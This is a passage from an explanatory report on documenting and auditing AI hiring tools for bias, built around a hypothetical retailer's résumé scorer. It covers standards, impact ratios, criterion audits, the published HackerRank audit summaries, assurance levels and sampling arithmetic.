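The analysts also tried a version without any employment dates. Its ratio was 0.94, but it rejected several past trainees who had done well. The retailer kept version 1.3, and the file should show both sets of figures and who made the choice. Galdon Clavell's checklist includes the types of algorithm that developers tested and dismissed. Even if a company has not searched systematically for less discriminatory models, a short comparison like this shows that it did not stop at the first acceptable result.

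The last record before launch is the sign-off, which is weak proof if it says only "Approved". An entry such as "Version 1.3 approved for the traineeship only, until 30 September. Known weakness: few women in the training data" shows what the manager accepted and when somebody must look again. ISO/IEC requires organisations to declare who took part in the decision, and those people must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system works. A refusal is especially informative. A folder with twelve approvals and no refusals could mean that the software was always good or that the manager signed whatever arrived. The postponed launch in March shows that the manager could withhold a signature and stop a launch.

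### After launch

Software that was fair in April may be unfair by November if the job attracts different applicants or the retailer retrains the model on newer data. ISO/IEC's draft required a written approach for ensuring that bias mitigation keeps working, with criteria for when to repeat the tests and enough logging to support them. The retailer might recalculate its pass rates every month and repeat the full test if the ratio falls below 0.80, if it retrains the model or if it uses the software for another job. A log that includes the uneventful months is better evidence than a sentence such as "Performance is monitored on an ongoing basis" because it shows that someone did the checks.

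Complaints can reveal problems that pass rates miss. Hall gives the example of screenout, where people with disabilities can't use an employment system. An applicant whose screen reader doesn't work with the upload page never receives a score, so she isn't counted in the selection rates, which could still be perfectly balanced. The complaint record should give the date, the software version, the cause, the repair and the person who closed the case. An empty log may only mean that applicants didn't know they could complain, so the retailer should also keep the notice that told them how.

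Organisations should keep their records after they retire a system. ISO/IEC's draft recommended retaining suitable documentation and data, partly so that people can still investigate old incidents.

### When nobody recorded who belongs to which group

All the retailer's figures depend on knowing which applicants are women. Many companies don't ask, and they may have no information at all on ethnicity, disability or religion. A model can discriminate without such data, though some believe otherwise. Favouring unbroken employment disadvantaged women even though the software had no data on who was a woman. A company that also lacks this data can't measure the resulting gap.

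A common solution is to withhold the information from the model but keep it available to testers. ISO/IEC's draft describes a credit-rating system that developers train without gender or first names, while holding gender separately for bias tests. The draft required such labelling for data-quality checks only where the group could be identified from the available data. Galdon Clavell similarly asks whether an organisation separates and de-identifies information it needs for checking but not for training.

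Hall reports that some organisations cite privacy as a reason not to collect data for bias tests, and considers this generally indefensible for companies that use AI commercially at scale. Privacy and bias testing do conflict, though. The EU AI Act allows companies to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. For example, they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Nobody can then repeat the test on the original data, so the company should at least keep the counts for each group, the test script, and a dated note of what it deleted and why.

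When people can choose whether to answer, the file should show how many didn't. Suppose 160 of the retailer's 200 applicants state their sex, and the software passes 48 of 80 men and 41 of 80 women. The impact ratio is 0.85, which is above the retailer's minimum. But the software passes only 13 of the 40 people who didn't answer, a rate of 33% against 56% for everybody else. If those 40 were 20 men, of whom 12 passed, and 20 women, of whom 1 passed, the true ratio for all 200 would be 0.70. The retailer can't know whether this happened, but it can record that the people missing from its test passed at a much lower rate and that the ratio of 0.85 may be misleading.

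Companies can also infer group membership. Large US consumer lenders, Hall writes, have for years used Bayesian improved surname geocoding, which estimates race from a person's name and ZIP code. The calculation combines how common each race is among people with that surname and how likely people of each race are to live in that area:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

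As a simplified example, suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are black and 40% are white. Her area is home to 3 in every 10,000 of the country's black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for black and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for white, so the estimated probability that she is black is 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 0.4), or about 82%. A lender can add up these probabilities over thousands of applicants to estimate a selection rate for each group without assigning a race to any individual. The method assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated among people of the same race.

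Errors in inferred data can hide a gap. If the retailer guesses sex from first names and mislabels 20 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women at random, the men's measured pass rate falls from 60% to about 56%, the women's rises from 42% to about 46%, and the ratio goes from 0.70 to 0.81. The retailer would appear to have met its own minimum. Real errors are rarely random, so they could also make a gap look larger. A useful record therefore identifies the data as inferred and includes the method, its reference data and an estimated error rate. The retailer could estimate that rate by comparing its guesses with the answers of applicants who stated their sex.

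Deepfakes, which are videos that AI has fabricated or altered, are harder to label by demographic group than a list of names. Hall's firm audited a deepfake detector and needed to know the demographic group of the people in the videos. A deepfake can combine one person's face with the body of someone from another group, so the face and body needed separate labels. Hall warns that the labelling takes a tremendous amount of manual work unless someone plans beforehand to collect this information from the people in the videos.

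### What the standards require

The main standards and guidelines on AI bias prescribe procedures, and like the EU AI Act, none sets a maximum gap between groups.

IEEE 7003-2024, from the engineers' professional body, is the standard most clearly about record-keeping. IEEE (2025) describes it as a set of processes for addressing bias when creating algorithms, including criteria for choosing validation data and guidelines for stating where an algorithm should not be used. Its central document is the "bias profile", which DLA Piper's *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025) describes as a single repository for everything a company considers about bias over the system's life, including its risk assessments, decisions and mitigation. The retailer's entries from January to November would make a reasonable bias profile. The profile can also record bias that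 a company wants. For example, a model that favours applicants with retail experience is biased in the statistical sense, but IEEE distinguishes such "productive bias" from the harmful kind.

ISO/IEC TS 12791, the specification behind many of the entries above, comes closest to prescribing a result because it requires the organisation to set its own numerical limits. The retailer could set its minimum impact ratio at 0.65 and pass with 0.70, but it would have to justify the 0.65 limit in writing, and a reader could judge the justification.

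In such documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. In ISO/IEC's draft, an organisation "shall" document its approach to testing in a test plan, but "should" record the results in a test completion report. Not every technique listed in the draft is legally safe everywhere. Using separate classifiers for different groups, for example, could break the US ban on adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

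European standards bodies are still working out how to apply this material. CEN/CENELEC (2024) adopted the ISO/IEC specification provisionally for an initial three years, with a review after two years to consider making it a full European standard. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), a draft European standard published in November, covers the assessment and treatment of bias in the context of the EU AI Act. The bias it addresses includes anything the provider and deployer specify as unwanted in their system, which again leaves much of the definition to the companies.

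ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system rather than for any one model. The system consists of the company's policies and objectives for AI and its processes for achieving them. The company must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and have senior managers review how well the arrangements work. It can then pay a certification body to check all this. The certificate is evidence that the retailer has a procedure for approving new software, but a reader still needs the records for version 1.3 to find out whether anyone followed the procedure for that release.

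NIST's documents are voluntary guidance. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (SP 1270; Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) divides bias into systemic, human, and statistical or computational kinds. NIST said a core message of the publication was to look for bias beyond data and software, in the social factors that influence how people develop technology. For the retailer, this would mean also recording why most of its past trainees were men, and who took part in defining a successful trainee. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). It recommends that organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but leaves them to decide which results are acceptable.

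### Datasheets and model cards

Two older kinds of document influenced much of this record-keeping. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modeled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet explains why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards the following year. These short documents accompany a trained model, describe its intended uses and report how well it performs for different groups.

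Datasheets and model cards were designed mainly for people deciding whether to use somebody else's data or model. They describe a finished product, so they don't need to include failed versions, alternatives the analysts rejected or a manager's decision to postpone the launch. A model card for version 1.3 could be accurate and complete and still leave out most of what a process auditor wants to know.

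In practice, many of these records are far from complete. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) studied the site's dataset cards and found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. These cards are public, and many are by hobbyists and researchers, so a company's internal files may be better or worse. But Verma and colleagues report that AI developers in industry who work on several projects at once often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

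New templates do not necessarily fix this. Amironesei and Dunietz propose a basic model template whose only required field identifies the model. Governance is recommended, while training and evaluation are optional, although more detailed profiles for particular uses can make them compulsory. A developer could therefore follow the basic template without mentioning a bias test. Galdon Clavell's adaptation of the model card is more demanding. It includes protected categories, impact rates for each, and the people responsible for governance. It also lists supporting documents, such as impact assessments and data-sharing agreements, and the organisation has to justify any that are unavailable.

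## How does a third-party auditor check the records?

The retailer wrote every entry in its own file, from the January list of at-risk groups to the November log. A third-party auditor has to check whether those entries are true and whether they satisfy the relevant law or standard. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, by Lam and colleagues, describes a procedure for this called the criterion audit. They all work for BABL AI, an auditing firm that has used the framework commercially since 2022. This gives them experience with such audits, but they acknowledge that they also have a business interest in audits becoming common.

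The auditor first scopes the system, using a questionnaire or interviews to learn what it does, who uses it and which of the company's procedures matter under the law. At the retailer, the auditor would learn that recruiters see only the applicants who pass, and that version 1.3 is in use. A mistake at this stage affects the rest of the audit. For example, if nobody mentions that a regional office runs a different version, the auditor will examine the wrong file.

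The retailer then submits documents for each audit criterion. The auditor reads them, asks for more documents or interviews staff if something is unclear, and forms an initial opinion on whether the documents, if true, would satisfy each criterion.

The auditor then verifies the records. Lam and colleagues suggest examining official communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. If the file records that the head of recruitment postponed the launch on 12 March, the auditor can look for messages from that week. The auditor can also ask the analyst to rerun the March script to see whether it still gives 60 men and 42 women. Repeating a calculation or procedure to check the recorded result is called re-performance. The auditor reaches a final opinion only after these checks.

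The auditor then publishes a report that includes at least the finding on each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The retailer may read the draft first, but only to point out factual errors and important omissions. Finally, the system receives a certificate that shows whether it passed or failed.

### Checking a test or running a new one

Lam and colleagues describe two ways to audit. In a direct assessment, the auditor runs the bias test or risk assessment. In indirect verification, the company runs it and the auditor checks the evidence. Accountants call these direct engagements and attestation engagements. Holistic AI's *NYC Bias Audits* describes a direct approach, in which the firm's own platform calculates the figures for each group. The criterion audit mainly uses indirect verification.

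Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, but it takes more work. Lam and colleagues point out that many organisations rely on dozens or hundreds of algorithms. They also argue that auditors who run their own tests may be too close to them to judge them impartially. That concern is fair, but a second auditor could review the first one's test. The weakness of indirect verification is harder to fix, because the auditor relies on the company's choices. If the retailer's analyst had dropped 20 low-scoring women from the data before running the March script, an auditor who reran it would get the same misleading ratio.

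BABL AI, whose chief executive, Shea Brown, co-wrote the framework, now offers both. In *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?*, Brown (2026) calls the direct engagement "the more thorough path" and recommends it to companies that need to convince an outside audience. It is more thorough for the measurement, but a process audit always needs some indirect verification because the auditor is examining the company's past conduct.

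### The criteria for hiring tools

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for audits under New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144. The eight Q criteria cover the disparate impact analysis, the G criteria cover governance, and the R criteria cover risk assessment.

| Criterion | What the company has to show |
|---|---|
| Q.A | Which tool it tested, including any separate automated parts |
| Q.B | Which data it used, why they were suitable, and how recent the data and the test are |
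| Q.C | Which groups it could compare (at least by race or ethnicity and by gender) and how it obtained this information |
| Q.D | Which result counts as favourable, and which user settings can change that result |
| Q.E | How it calculated the selection rate, or the share of each group scoring above the median |
| Q.F | Which group had the highest rate and which had lower ones, including combinations such as black women |
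| Q.G | The impact ratio for every group with a lower rate, and the uncertainty in it |
| Q.H | Whether the gaps are statistically significant |
| G.A | Who is accountable for the risk of disparate impact |
| G.B | What that person or committee must do, and that they can influence changes to the product |
| G.C | That they have carried out those duties |
| R.A | A risk assessment of the tool, less than a year old |
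| R.B | The bias risks it identified at each stage of the tool's life, and the people affected |
| R.C | How it weighed those risks, for example by likelihood and severity, and why |

The law explicitly requires only the disparate impact analysis. Lam and colleagues added governance and risk assessment because they consider an impact ratio unreliable unless the auditor knows how the company arrived at it. The ratio depends on many choices, including what the company counts as a favourable result, which it must justify under Q.D. The same tool could look fair if the company counts interviews and unfair if it counts job offers.

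Findings from one of the three parts can also help auditors check the others. Lam and colleagues imagine a hiring tool that displays candidates in pages, where recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page. An auditor who finds this in the risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios, because the ratios would not reflect the advantage of appearing on the first page if the company counted everyone on the list as selected.

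Some criteria sound stricter than they are. If an impact ratio is below 0.8, Q.G requires the company to justify the group's disadvantage but not to reduce it. Q.H requires a two-sample z-test for samples of 30 or more and Fisher's exact test for smaller ones. A company that uses the right test can meet Q.H even if the gap is highly significant. Q.F and Q.H refer to the federal employee-selection guidelines that the EEOC has now voted to rescind, so auditors who use these criteria will need another basis for them.

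None of the 14 criteria directly covers whether the company did anything to reduce bias. Lam and colleagues attribute this to the law, which prescribes how to disclose impact ratios but does not require employers to act on them. The closest criterion is G.C, which is about whether the people responsible for the risk have done their job.

### Evidence that somebody did the job

Suppose the retailer has made its head of recruitment, J. Mills, accountable for bias in its hiring software. Her written duties are to read every bias test, approve or refuse each launch, and review the pass rates every month.

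The retailer would probably pass G.C if it submitted the March test with her signature, her email postponing the launch, a server log confirming that version 1.2 never went live, and her dated notes from each monthly review. These records come from different people and systems and are consistent with each other.

The retailer would fail if its only evidence were Mills's job description, because that shows only that she has duties, which G.B covers. It would also fail if she did her first review a week after the audit began, because sub-criterion G.C.1 requires the company to have carried out the duties before the audit's start date. A company therefore can't pass by setting up a committee when the audit starts.

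The auditor would have more questions about other files. If there are no notes for May, the auditor might ask whether Mills was on leave and who stood in for her. If somebody created all the notes on one afternoon in October, the auditor would want calendar entries or messages from the earlier months. If Mills approved twelve launches and refused none, the auditor could ask what would make her refuse, then look for a launch where an analyst had raised a concern. The criteria do not specify how many missed reviews are too many. Lam and colleagues admit that auditors must make such judgements themselves and currently learn how to make them mostly on the job.

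BABL AI follows *AS 1105* where it applies. This is the standard on evidence from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies. The standard requires evidence to be sufficient, meaning that there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning that it is relevant and reliable. A large amount of evidence does not make up for poor quality. Fifty emails assuring the auditor that Mills takes fairness seriously would be weaker evidence than a record of one launch that she stopped.

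Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is an original document. Interviews with staff are never enough on their own to show that a control works. Observation is better, but it covers only the moment when the auditor is watching, and people may behave differently when watched. If the auditor sees Mills conduct a careful review in November, that does not show she was as careful in June.

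The PCAOB also requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that a company produces, or test the company's controls over that information. For the retailer's spreadsheet of 200 résumés, the auditor would trace some rows back to the original applications to check for invented or altered rows, and look up some original applications in the spreadsheet to check for missing ones. Under a recent addition to the standard, auditors must also consider whether a company has changed electronic information it received from outsiders. If the retailer forwards a supplier's test report, the auditor could ask the supplier for its own copy and compare the two.

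### What a published audit contains

BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes how the firm audited companies. Before an audit, it questioned the company to check whether it had tested its tool enough to qualify, and gave guidance if it had not. The company then uploaded its documents to an online portal. BABL AI's auditors inspected them, interviewed employees about how they had produced the results, watched staff carry out selected parts of the analysis, examined samples of the test data, and questioned the people responsible for oversight. The audit ended in one of three opinions: pass, minor remediations or fail. The firm concedes that companies can still lie in ways it can't detect. According to Brown, most audits now take five to eight weeks.

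BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) reports one such audit. HackerRank sells online coding tests to employers, and this system flags candidates who may have had outside help. HackerRank ran the bias test itself, treating unflagged candidates as selected. BABL AI checked the work and gave it a pass on all 14 criteria in July 2024.

The published summary lets a reader check some of the arithmetic. Women had a selection rate of 78.4% and men 79.8%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.982, as printed. The rate for black candidates was 76.2% and for Hispanic candidates, the highest group, 86.0%. Dividing these gives 0.886, but the summary has 0.866. There are other discrepancies:

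- Black men and black women appear in identical rows of 807 people each, although the summary counts only 1,070 black candidates in total.
- The summary gives 1,797 white and 1,184 Asian candidates in one table, but the rows for men and women in another add up to 1,100 white and 1,621 Asian candidates. The selection rates suggest that somebody swapped the two labels.
- Including people of unknown group, the gender table covers 5,967 candidates and the race table 6,234.

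This copy is from HackerRank's help pages and was last updated five months after the opinion, so somebody may have introduced the errors when transferring the tables. None of the errors takes a ratio for a sizeable group below 0.8. Publishing counts as well as ratios is useful, since a reader with only the ratios could not have found most of these errors.

The summary records a pass for Q.H but gives no significance figures. If the printed counts and rates are right, the gap between Hispanic and black candidates has a z of about 5.9. The gap is therefore almost certainly not due to chance, even though the system met the four-fifths threshold. However, HackerRank inferred race and gender from names, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. BABL AI drew attention to this in an "emphasis of matter", a paragraph that warns readers about something without changing the auditor's opinion.

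HackerRank last tested the system on 10 May 2023, more than 14 months before the opinion. Under Q.B, the test must be less than a year old when the audit starts or follow a major update. Otherwise, the company must justify relying on it. The summary does not give the audit's start date, so readers can't tell which of these applied.

Readers can check much less about governance. The summary names a Committee on Automated Decision Making Tools as the accountable party, but for G.C it gives only the criterion and the word "PASS". It omits how often the committee met, whether the committee ever changed the product, and what BABL AI saw. For the risk assessment, by contrast, it lists a spreadsheet, narrative notes and verbal testimony as evidence. A company may have good reasons to keep its minutes private, but the auditor could write "we read the minutes of six meetings and traced two decisions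 to changes in the software" without revealing anything sensitive.

A second summary, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024), concerns software that checks webcam pictures for candidates who have left or been joined by someone else. HackerRank tested it on a public collection of face photographs, and every group had a selection rate of 100% and an impact ratio of 1.000. Such photographs may be much easier for the software than a dim webcam picture of someone looking down at a keyboard. HackerRank also described using 100 images per category, while the tables list 28,000 samples. Repeated sampling may explain the difference, but the summary does not include an explanation. BABL AI again gave a pass while warning that the test data were limited.

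Lam and colleagues would have auditors certify a fail as well as a pass. But under the method in the HackerRank summaries, the auditor drafts the report and certifies the algorithm if the company passes. The public may therefore see few reports of failed audits.

A pass is also easy to misread. BABL AI said in both HackerRank summaries that it had not certified the systems as "bias-free". But a cover note to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) for another vendor, Harver, said the findings ensured "that our tools are fair and unbiased".

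### How confident the auditor has to be

BABL AI gave HackerRank "reasonable assurance", a term from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The IAASB, a board that sets auditing standards used in many countries, issued this international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. It has two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion, such as "The retailer tested every version for bias before launch." For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and states only whether anything has come to light that suggests the retailer did not.

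Limited and reasonable assurance differ in the work the auditor does before giving an opinion. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview Mills, look over the monthly totals and read two or three files. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would normally examine more files, test whether the sign-off procedure works, and seek evidence from outside the company. Limited assurance can range from just above trivial to just below reasonable, so the IAASB requires the report to summarise what the auditor did.

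Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because auditors test selectively, rely on judgement, and mostly see evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive. The assurance also covers only the claim in the opinion. For HackerRank, BABL AI gave assurance that the company's bias testing and results met the criteria, not that the system treats candidates fairly.

Auditors decide how much to check by considering how they could end up endorsing a false claim. In PCAOB's *AS 1101*, audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially wrong. Inherent risk is how prone a claim is to serious error before anybody checks it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks will fail to prevent or catch the error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor will miss it too. The PCAOB gives no formula, but AccountingTools' *Audit risk model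 definition* has the usual one:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Take a company's claim that it checked all its models for bias before launch. Deadlines were tight and nobody enjoyed the paperwork, so the auditor puts the inherent risk at 80%. A manager was supposed to block any launch without a signed test, but did so unreliably, so control risk is 50%. Multiplying these gives a 40% chance that a false claim reaches the auditor. If the auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5%:

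detection risk = 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125

The auditor's own checks must therefore miss no more than 12.5% of false claims. If the manager signed everything without reading it, control risk would be 100% and the limit would drop to 6.25%, so the auditor would have to do more work. An auditor who wants to rely on the manager's checks must first test them.

The numbers are less exact than they look. Nobody can measure an inherent risk of 80%, and the IAASB treats assessing these risks as a matter of professional judgement. The formula is still useful because it shows how weak internal checks increase an auditor's work.

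### How many files to open

The retailer has few versions of its résumé software, so an auditor can examine every one. A large bank may have thousands of models, and its auditor would normally take a sample. Suppose the bank claims to have checked every model for bias before launch but skipped the check for 5% of them. A randomly chosen file then has a 95% chance of looking fine. The chance that a sample of n files includes at least one skipped check is:

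1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 25 files, this chance is about 72%, and raising it to 95% takes 59 files. Reaching the 12.5% detection risk from the earlier example would take 41 files, assuming the auditor never misreads one.

Finding rarer failures takes much larger samples. If the bank skipped the check for only 1% of its models, a sample of 25 files would include one of them 22% of the time, and the auditor would need 299 files for a 95% chance. The formula is meant for a large number of models. At a company with 100 models, 5 of them unchecked, the auditor would need to sample 45 files for a 95% chance, which is fewer than the 59 the formula gives but nearly half of the company's files.

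A clean sample of 59 files is good evidence that the bank skipped fewer than 5% of its checks, but it doesn't show that the bank skipped none. If the auditor opens 25 files and finds one without a check, the best estimate of the failure rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from well under 1% to about 20%. The auditor would then need to open more files and find out why that check was missing.

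These calculations hold only if the auditor picks the files at random. If the bank picks them, it can choose its best files. An auditor may also pick risky files, such as models launched just before a deadline, which is often a good way to find problems. But under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor can't project the results from those files to the rest.

The list of models must also be complete, because a model missing from it can't be sampled. Missing models may also be the most likely to have skipped their bias checks, since the same carelessness could explain both omissions. The auditor can compare the bank's list with an independent record, such as a record of the software running on its servers or of its payments to suppliers.

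### What the auditor needs to see

An auditor's checks depend on what the auditor can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box access lets them examine part of those workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, such as documentation, source code, training data, details of how the company uses the system, and the results of internal tests.

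Process auditors depend mainly on outside-the-box access. An auditor can learn from documents and interviews what the retailer says it did in March, but also needs the résumés and the script to confirm the recorded ratio. The training data would show whether the model learned from 1,003 men and 137 women. In a similar example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor who learns that a developer used an unrepresentative group of people to produce training data then knows which social biases to look for.

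According to the retailer's file, retraining raised the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.86. To confirm the effect of this mitigation step, an auditor would run versions 1.2 and 1.3 on the same résumés, which is possible only if the retailer kept the old version. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can better judge whether a fix worked if they have the old and new versions of a model and the data developers used to change it.

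White-box access could help an auditor detect biased reasoning in a system that passes simple statistical tests for discrimination. The retailer removed years of unbroken employment from the model, but the model might still be inferring applicants' sex from other information. An auditor could try to predict each applicant's sex from the model's internal calculations. If the auditor couldn't, that would be some evidence that the model was not using sex indirectly. Casper and colleagues suggest a similar test for whether a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics, though they acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

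Later in 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argued that every audit needs at least black-box access. Such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system, works with any internal model design, and lets the auditor try new inputs. The paper also warned that overly broad access could harm a company's competitive position or help people exploit weaknesses in its system. The two papers are largely compatible despite their titles, because black-box access can be necessary for every audit and still be insufficient for a rigorous one.

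Being able to query the live system helps even a process auditor, because the retailer's records may describe version 1.3 accurately while its website runs different software. The auditor can check for this by sending the 200 test résumés through the live system and comparing the results with the file.

Companies often object that auditors could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work through an interface that runs their tests without letting them copy the model, or sit in a secure room on the company's premises. The company can also give auditors a mock model and mock data for developing their tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones. Financial auditors already handle confidential information under contracts and professional rules that hold them liable for leaks.

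Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results. In the HackerRank summaries, BABL AI lists documents, interviews, observed calculations and samples of test data. It does not say how large the samples were, or whether its auditors saw the source code or ran the systems themselves.

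## What can the evidence prove, and what escapes it?

Suppose the retailer builds version 1.4 of its résumé software and adds a line to the file: "Training data reweighted to correct for shortage of women." The auditor finds the line and reports that the retailer took a step against bias. The auditor may have established only that the line exists, but some readers will conclude that women now have a fairer chance of a traineeship.

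Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. A model learns by reducing its total error. The retailer has 1,003 men's résumés and only 137 women's, so mistakes about women add little to the total. If each woman's résumé counts 7.3 times (1,003 ÷ 137), the two groups have equal total weight. Readers of an audit report could easily confuse six claims about this step, each of which needs different evidence.

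| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A record exists | The dated entry in the file |
| The retailer reweighted the data | The training code, and logs from a system that the analysts can't edit |
| It did so as described | The archived data, code and settings, so that the auditor can retrain the model and compare it with version 1.4 |
| Reweighting suited the problem | An analysis of what caused the gap and which other remedies were available |
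| It reduced the gap in tests | Results with and without the weights, on résumés that the analysts had not used to build the model |
| It reduces the gap in use | Real decisions for each group, including the recruiters' decisions, and an estimate of what would have happened without the weights |

### Where a document review stops

The auditor can confirm from documents alone that the record exists and fits the rest of the file. Server logs are good evidence that the analysts also trained a model that day, but not that the weights had any effect. The script might calculate the weights and save them in a column that the training program never reads. Or the analysts might have capped the weights at 3 because higher values made the model erratic, then forgotten to update the file. The auditor could discover either problem by retraining the model and comparing the result with version 1.4. Training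 usually involves random choices, so the retailer also has to keep the random seed, a number that lets a computer repeat them.

Even a perfect match doesn't show that reweighting was the right remedy. Suppose 602 of the men (60%) and 55 of the women (40%) received a 4 or 5 from their manager, which counts as success. Counting every woman 7.3 times leaves the women's success rate at 40%, so the model can still learn that women succeed less often.

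Another common form of reweighting removes this difference. It gives each combination of sex and rating its own weight:

weight = number expected if sex and rating were unrelated ÷ actual number

Overall, 657 of the 1,140 trainees were successful, or 57.6%. At that rate, about 79 of the 137 women would have been successful and 58 unsuccessful. Each of the 55 women who were successful therefore counts 79 ÷ 55 = 1.44 times, and each of the other 82 counts 58 ÷ 82 = 0.71 times. With weights calculated the same way for the men, both groups have a weighted success rate of 57.6%. This is a sensible remedy if managers underrated women, but if the ratings were accurate, it would train the model on a pattern that doesn't exist. To choose between the two forms, the retailer needs evidence about its managers, such as whether men and women with similar sales figures received similar ratings.

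An improvement in test results can also be due to chance. On 200 new résumés, suppose the software passes 57 of 100 men and 49 of 100 women without the weights, and 55 men and 51 women with them. The impact ratio rises from 0.86 to 0.93, but perhaps only four applicants' results changed. If each change were equally likely to narrow or widen the gap, all four would narrow it one time in 16. The auditor would want a larger test before concluding that the weights helped.

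Once the software is in use, different people apply, so the gap could shrink for reasons unrelated to the weights. The retailer could isolate the effect of the weights by also scoring the same applicants with an unweighted model, without acting on those scores.

### What escapes an auditor

Some of the records an auditor receives may be false. The audit firm BABL AI admits that companies can "lie, hide problems, or modify testing results in ways we can't detect". It designs its procedures to prevent this and focuses them on the greatest risks, but says the problem remains.

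Records are much easier to omit than to invent. An analyst who makes up a meeting in March must also make up the calendar entries, messages and software history that go with it. But suppose analysts try 20 changes that have no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a significant improvement. There is a 64% chance that at least one will. If one does and the analysts file only that test, the auditor can rerun it, get the same figures and find nothing false.

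The audit criteria may also allow a poor metric. New York's hiring law lets a company that scores applicants compare the share of each group scoring above the median. Suppose the retailer has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 50 of each score above the median, for a ratio of 1. If recruiters contact only the 20 highest scorers, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of women's contact rate to men's is 0.33. An honest analyst following the rule could produce the same misleading figure as a company that chose the metric to hide a gap.

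The auditee usually helps set the scope. Under the New York criteria of Lam and colleagues, for example, the company defines the tool. University researchers who audited the hiring company pymetrics also agreed on the scope with the company. If the retailer defines its tool as the résumé scorer, the auditor may never examine the advertising software that determines who sees the vacancy.

A supplier's audit may not cover the version that a particular employer uses. Suppose a supplier has two customers, each with its own cut-off and its own list of desirable skills:

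| | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio (women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 250 of 500 | 275 of 500 | 1.10 |
| Customer B | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 310 of 600 | 305 of 600 | 0.98 |

For customer A, women have the highest selection rate, so the men's official ratio would be 0.91. An auditor who saw only the combined figures would find almost no gap, although customer B's version passes women at half the rate of men. Customer B could still truthfully tell its applicants that an independent auditor had checked the product.

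Companies also change their software after the auditor leaves. The retailer could release version 1.5 the next morning, with new training data and no weights, and the report on version 1.4 would still be on its website. A dishonest company could also show the auditor one model while using another. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which the company's software behaved differently during tests.

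The retailer's mitigation steps may also miss bias in components it buys from other companies. For example, it might use a supplier's language model to turn each résumé into numbers, then train its own scorer on them. Reweighting affects the scorer, but it can't change what the language model has already learned about women's names or women's colleges. The retailer may have no access to the supplier's training data, and the supplier might update the model without warning. An auditor can check whether the contract requires notice of updates and whether the retailer repeats its tests after each one.

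Finally, people make decisions after the software does. If version 1.4 passes 55 of 100 men and 51 of 100 women, its impact ratio is 0.93. If recruiters then read the résumés that passed and invite 28 men and 20 women to interview, the ratio for interviews is 20 ÷ 28, or 0.71. Even if every record of the reweighting is accurate, the retailer still has a gap that its model did not cause.

### What an imperfect audit can still do

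A defender of process audits could accept all these gaps and still argue that an audit can be useful without proving fairness. It can reveal skipped work, make somebody responsible, and leave evidence for a later court case.

The argument about missing work is the strongest, because an auditor who can't tell whether a bias test was good can often tell when no test was done. South Wales Police lost its case over facial recognition on this point, although there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. But the audit criteria must require the work. New York's criteria don't require mitigation, so a company that measured a large gap and ignored it could pass. Someone who can act on the failure must also learn of it. If an auditor tells only the retailer that the retailer never tested version 1.4, the retailer can ignore the finding.

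BABL AI's audits require naming an accountable person, which makes a difference if that person can stop a launch and has to answer for approving one. A committee that meets once a year to receive a summary would be accountable mostly in name.

The records' value as evidence depends on whether they survive, whether the injured person can obtain them, and whether a court treats them as relevant. California's employment rules, described earlier, meet these conditions fairly well. A company might still argue that the test results are confidential legal advice because its lawyers ordered the tests.

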